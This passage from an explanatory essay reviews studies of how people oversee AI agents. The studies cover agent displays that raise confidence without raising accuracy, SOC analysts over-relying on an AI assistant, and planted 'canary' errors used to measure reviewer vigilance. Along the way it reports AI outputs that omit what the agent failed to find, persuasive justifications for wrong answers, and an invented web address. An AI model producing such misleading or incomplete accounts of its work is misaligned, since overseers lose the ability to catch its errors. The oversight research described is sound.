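The detection rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and they might check more carefully at work. The study supports the claim that confidence is a poor measure of oversight more strongly than the claim that reviewers generally miss 61% of errors.

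### Why better displays may not be enough

A clearer account of an agent's work can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people, on an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In the last study, a new display listed the question's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots.

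People took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 without it. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the display and 35 without it, which is no meaningful improvement. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The samples are small, but they suggest that a row of green ticks can reassure people more than it improves their judgment.

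In an earlier study in the series, people often explained their wrong approvals by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, while others said that there was supporting evidence. This is a reason for caution about the SOC screenshots, which may have persuaded analysts partly because reports with screenshots looked familiar. People also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps can easily omit.

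Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Relying on passing tests saves time when the tests are thorough, but it would have missed every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

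Security practitioners worry about the same habit. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees generally rated over-reliance highest of the five risks they were shown, because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. One SOC manager said people trust a tool, skip a review because the tool has worked well, and then keep skipping it. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always verify a model's output.

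Many of the safeguards interviewees proposed were still plans. Nearly all mentioned using document retrieval to give models relevant company information, but only one reported doing so. Some wanted models to give reasons and sources, while others pointed out that a model can produce a convincing case for a wrong answer. Views on who should use the tools also conflicted. Interviewees saw large benefits for junior staff, but some thought only experts could reliably spot the errors. The interviews record practitioners' fears but don't measure how often the problems they fear occur.

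### Earned trust or over-reliance

Analysts in the university study did not appear to accept the Companion's recommendations blindly. They rejected about a third of them, supplied missing information by hand in 12 tickets and caught the invented web address. The researchers see this as a sign that the analysts remained vigilant.

But analysts made the verdict less severe in 34 tickets and more severe in only two, and they never added an action or chose a stronger one. They also accepted all 38 benign verdicts. The Companion may have been right about all 38, or the analysts may not have looked hard enough to find an attack it had missed. The records would look the same either way, and missing an attack is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

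A high acceptance rate is poor evidence of either good or bad oversight. If 5 of 100 drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer accepts 95 and one who approves everything accepts 100. Late in the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," which could reflect justified trust or dependence.

Lijo's model gives one standard for when an analyst could stop checking. In the example, where the threshold is 0.85%, she would need to fully check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. The university study had 108 drafts, and at least two contained clear errors (the irrelevant malware file and the invented address). Under the example's cost assumptions, analysts should keep checking.

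### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors to estimate how many flaws go undetected. Planted errors can also test individual reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues call them "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change duties or get more training. They also suggest watching for shorter reviews, fewer disagreements and fewer requests for evidence. Those changes would also occur if the agent improved, whereas a missed canary is a definite failure by the reviewer.

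The test also needs correct drafts, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some correct and some with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If 5% of the system's ratings were wrong, reviewers like these would object to about 12 of every 100 ratings, and only about two of those objections would be right.

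The experts didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating contained a planted error, compared with 17% when it was correct. A test in a security operations center should therefore record both whether the analyst expresses doubt and whether she changes the verdict or action.

Which errors a test includes also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Human reviewers may also miss omissions, as they do in summaries. A good test would include a draft about machine H that leaves out the installation record, and another with a genuine screenshot of the wrong address.

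Small SOCs would need a long time to plant enough errors to measure how often analysts catch them. If one in 20 of the 108 tickets had contained a planted error, there would have been about five. Even if analysts had caught all five, their true detection rate could plausibly have been as low as 55%. If they caught 24 of 30 planted errors, their true rate would probably be between 61% and 92%. Someone would also have to correct each missed planted error before it affected a real decision.

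Analysts who know about the test may be more careful, which is useful but could make the results overstate how well they ordinarily perform. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff. Analysts might then learn to spot typical planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

Two other measurements could fill some of the gaps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record which AI-written work people reviewed and what defects were found later. These records would capture real errors, but only those that somebody eventually discovers. A SOC could also have a second analyst investigate a random sample of tickets without seeing the AI's draft. If that analyst found attacks among tickets that the Companion and the first analyst had both closed as benign, heavy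 reuse would look much more like over-reliance. But if both analysts had only the same incomplete logs, they could agree and still be wrong.
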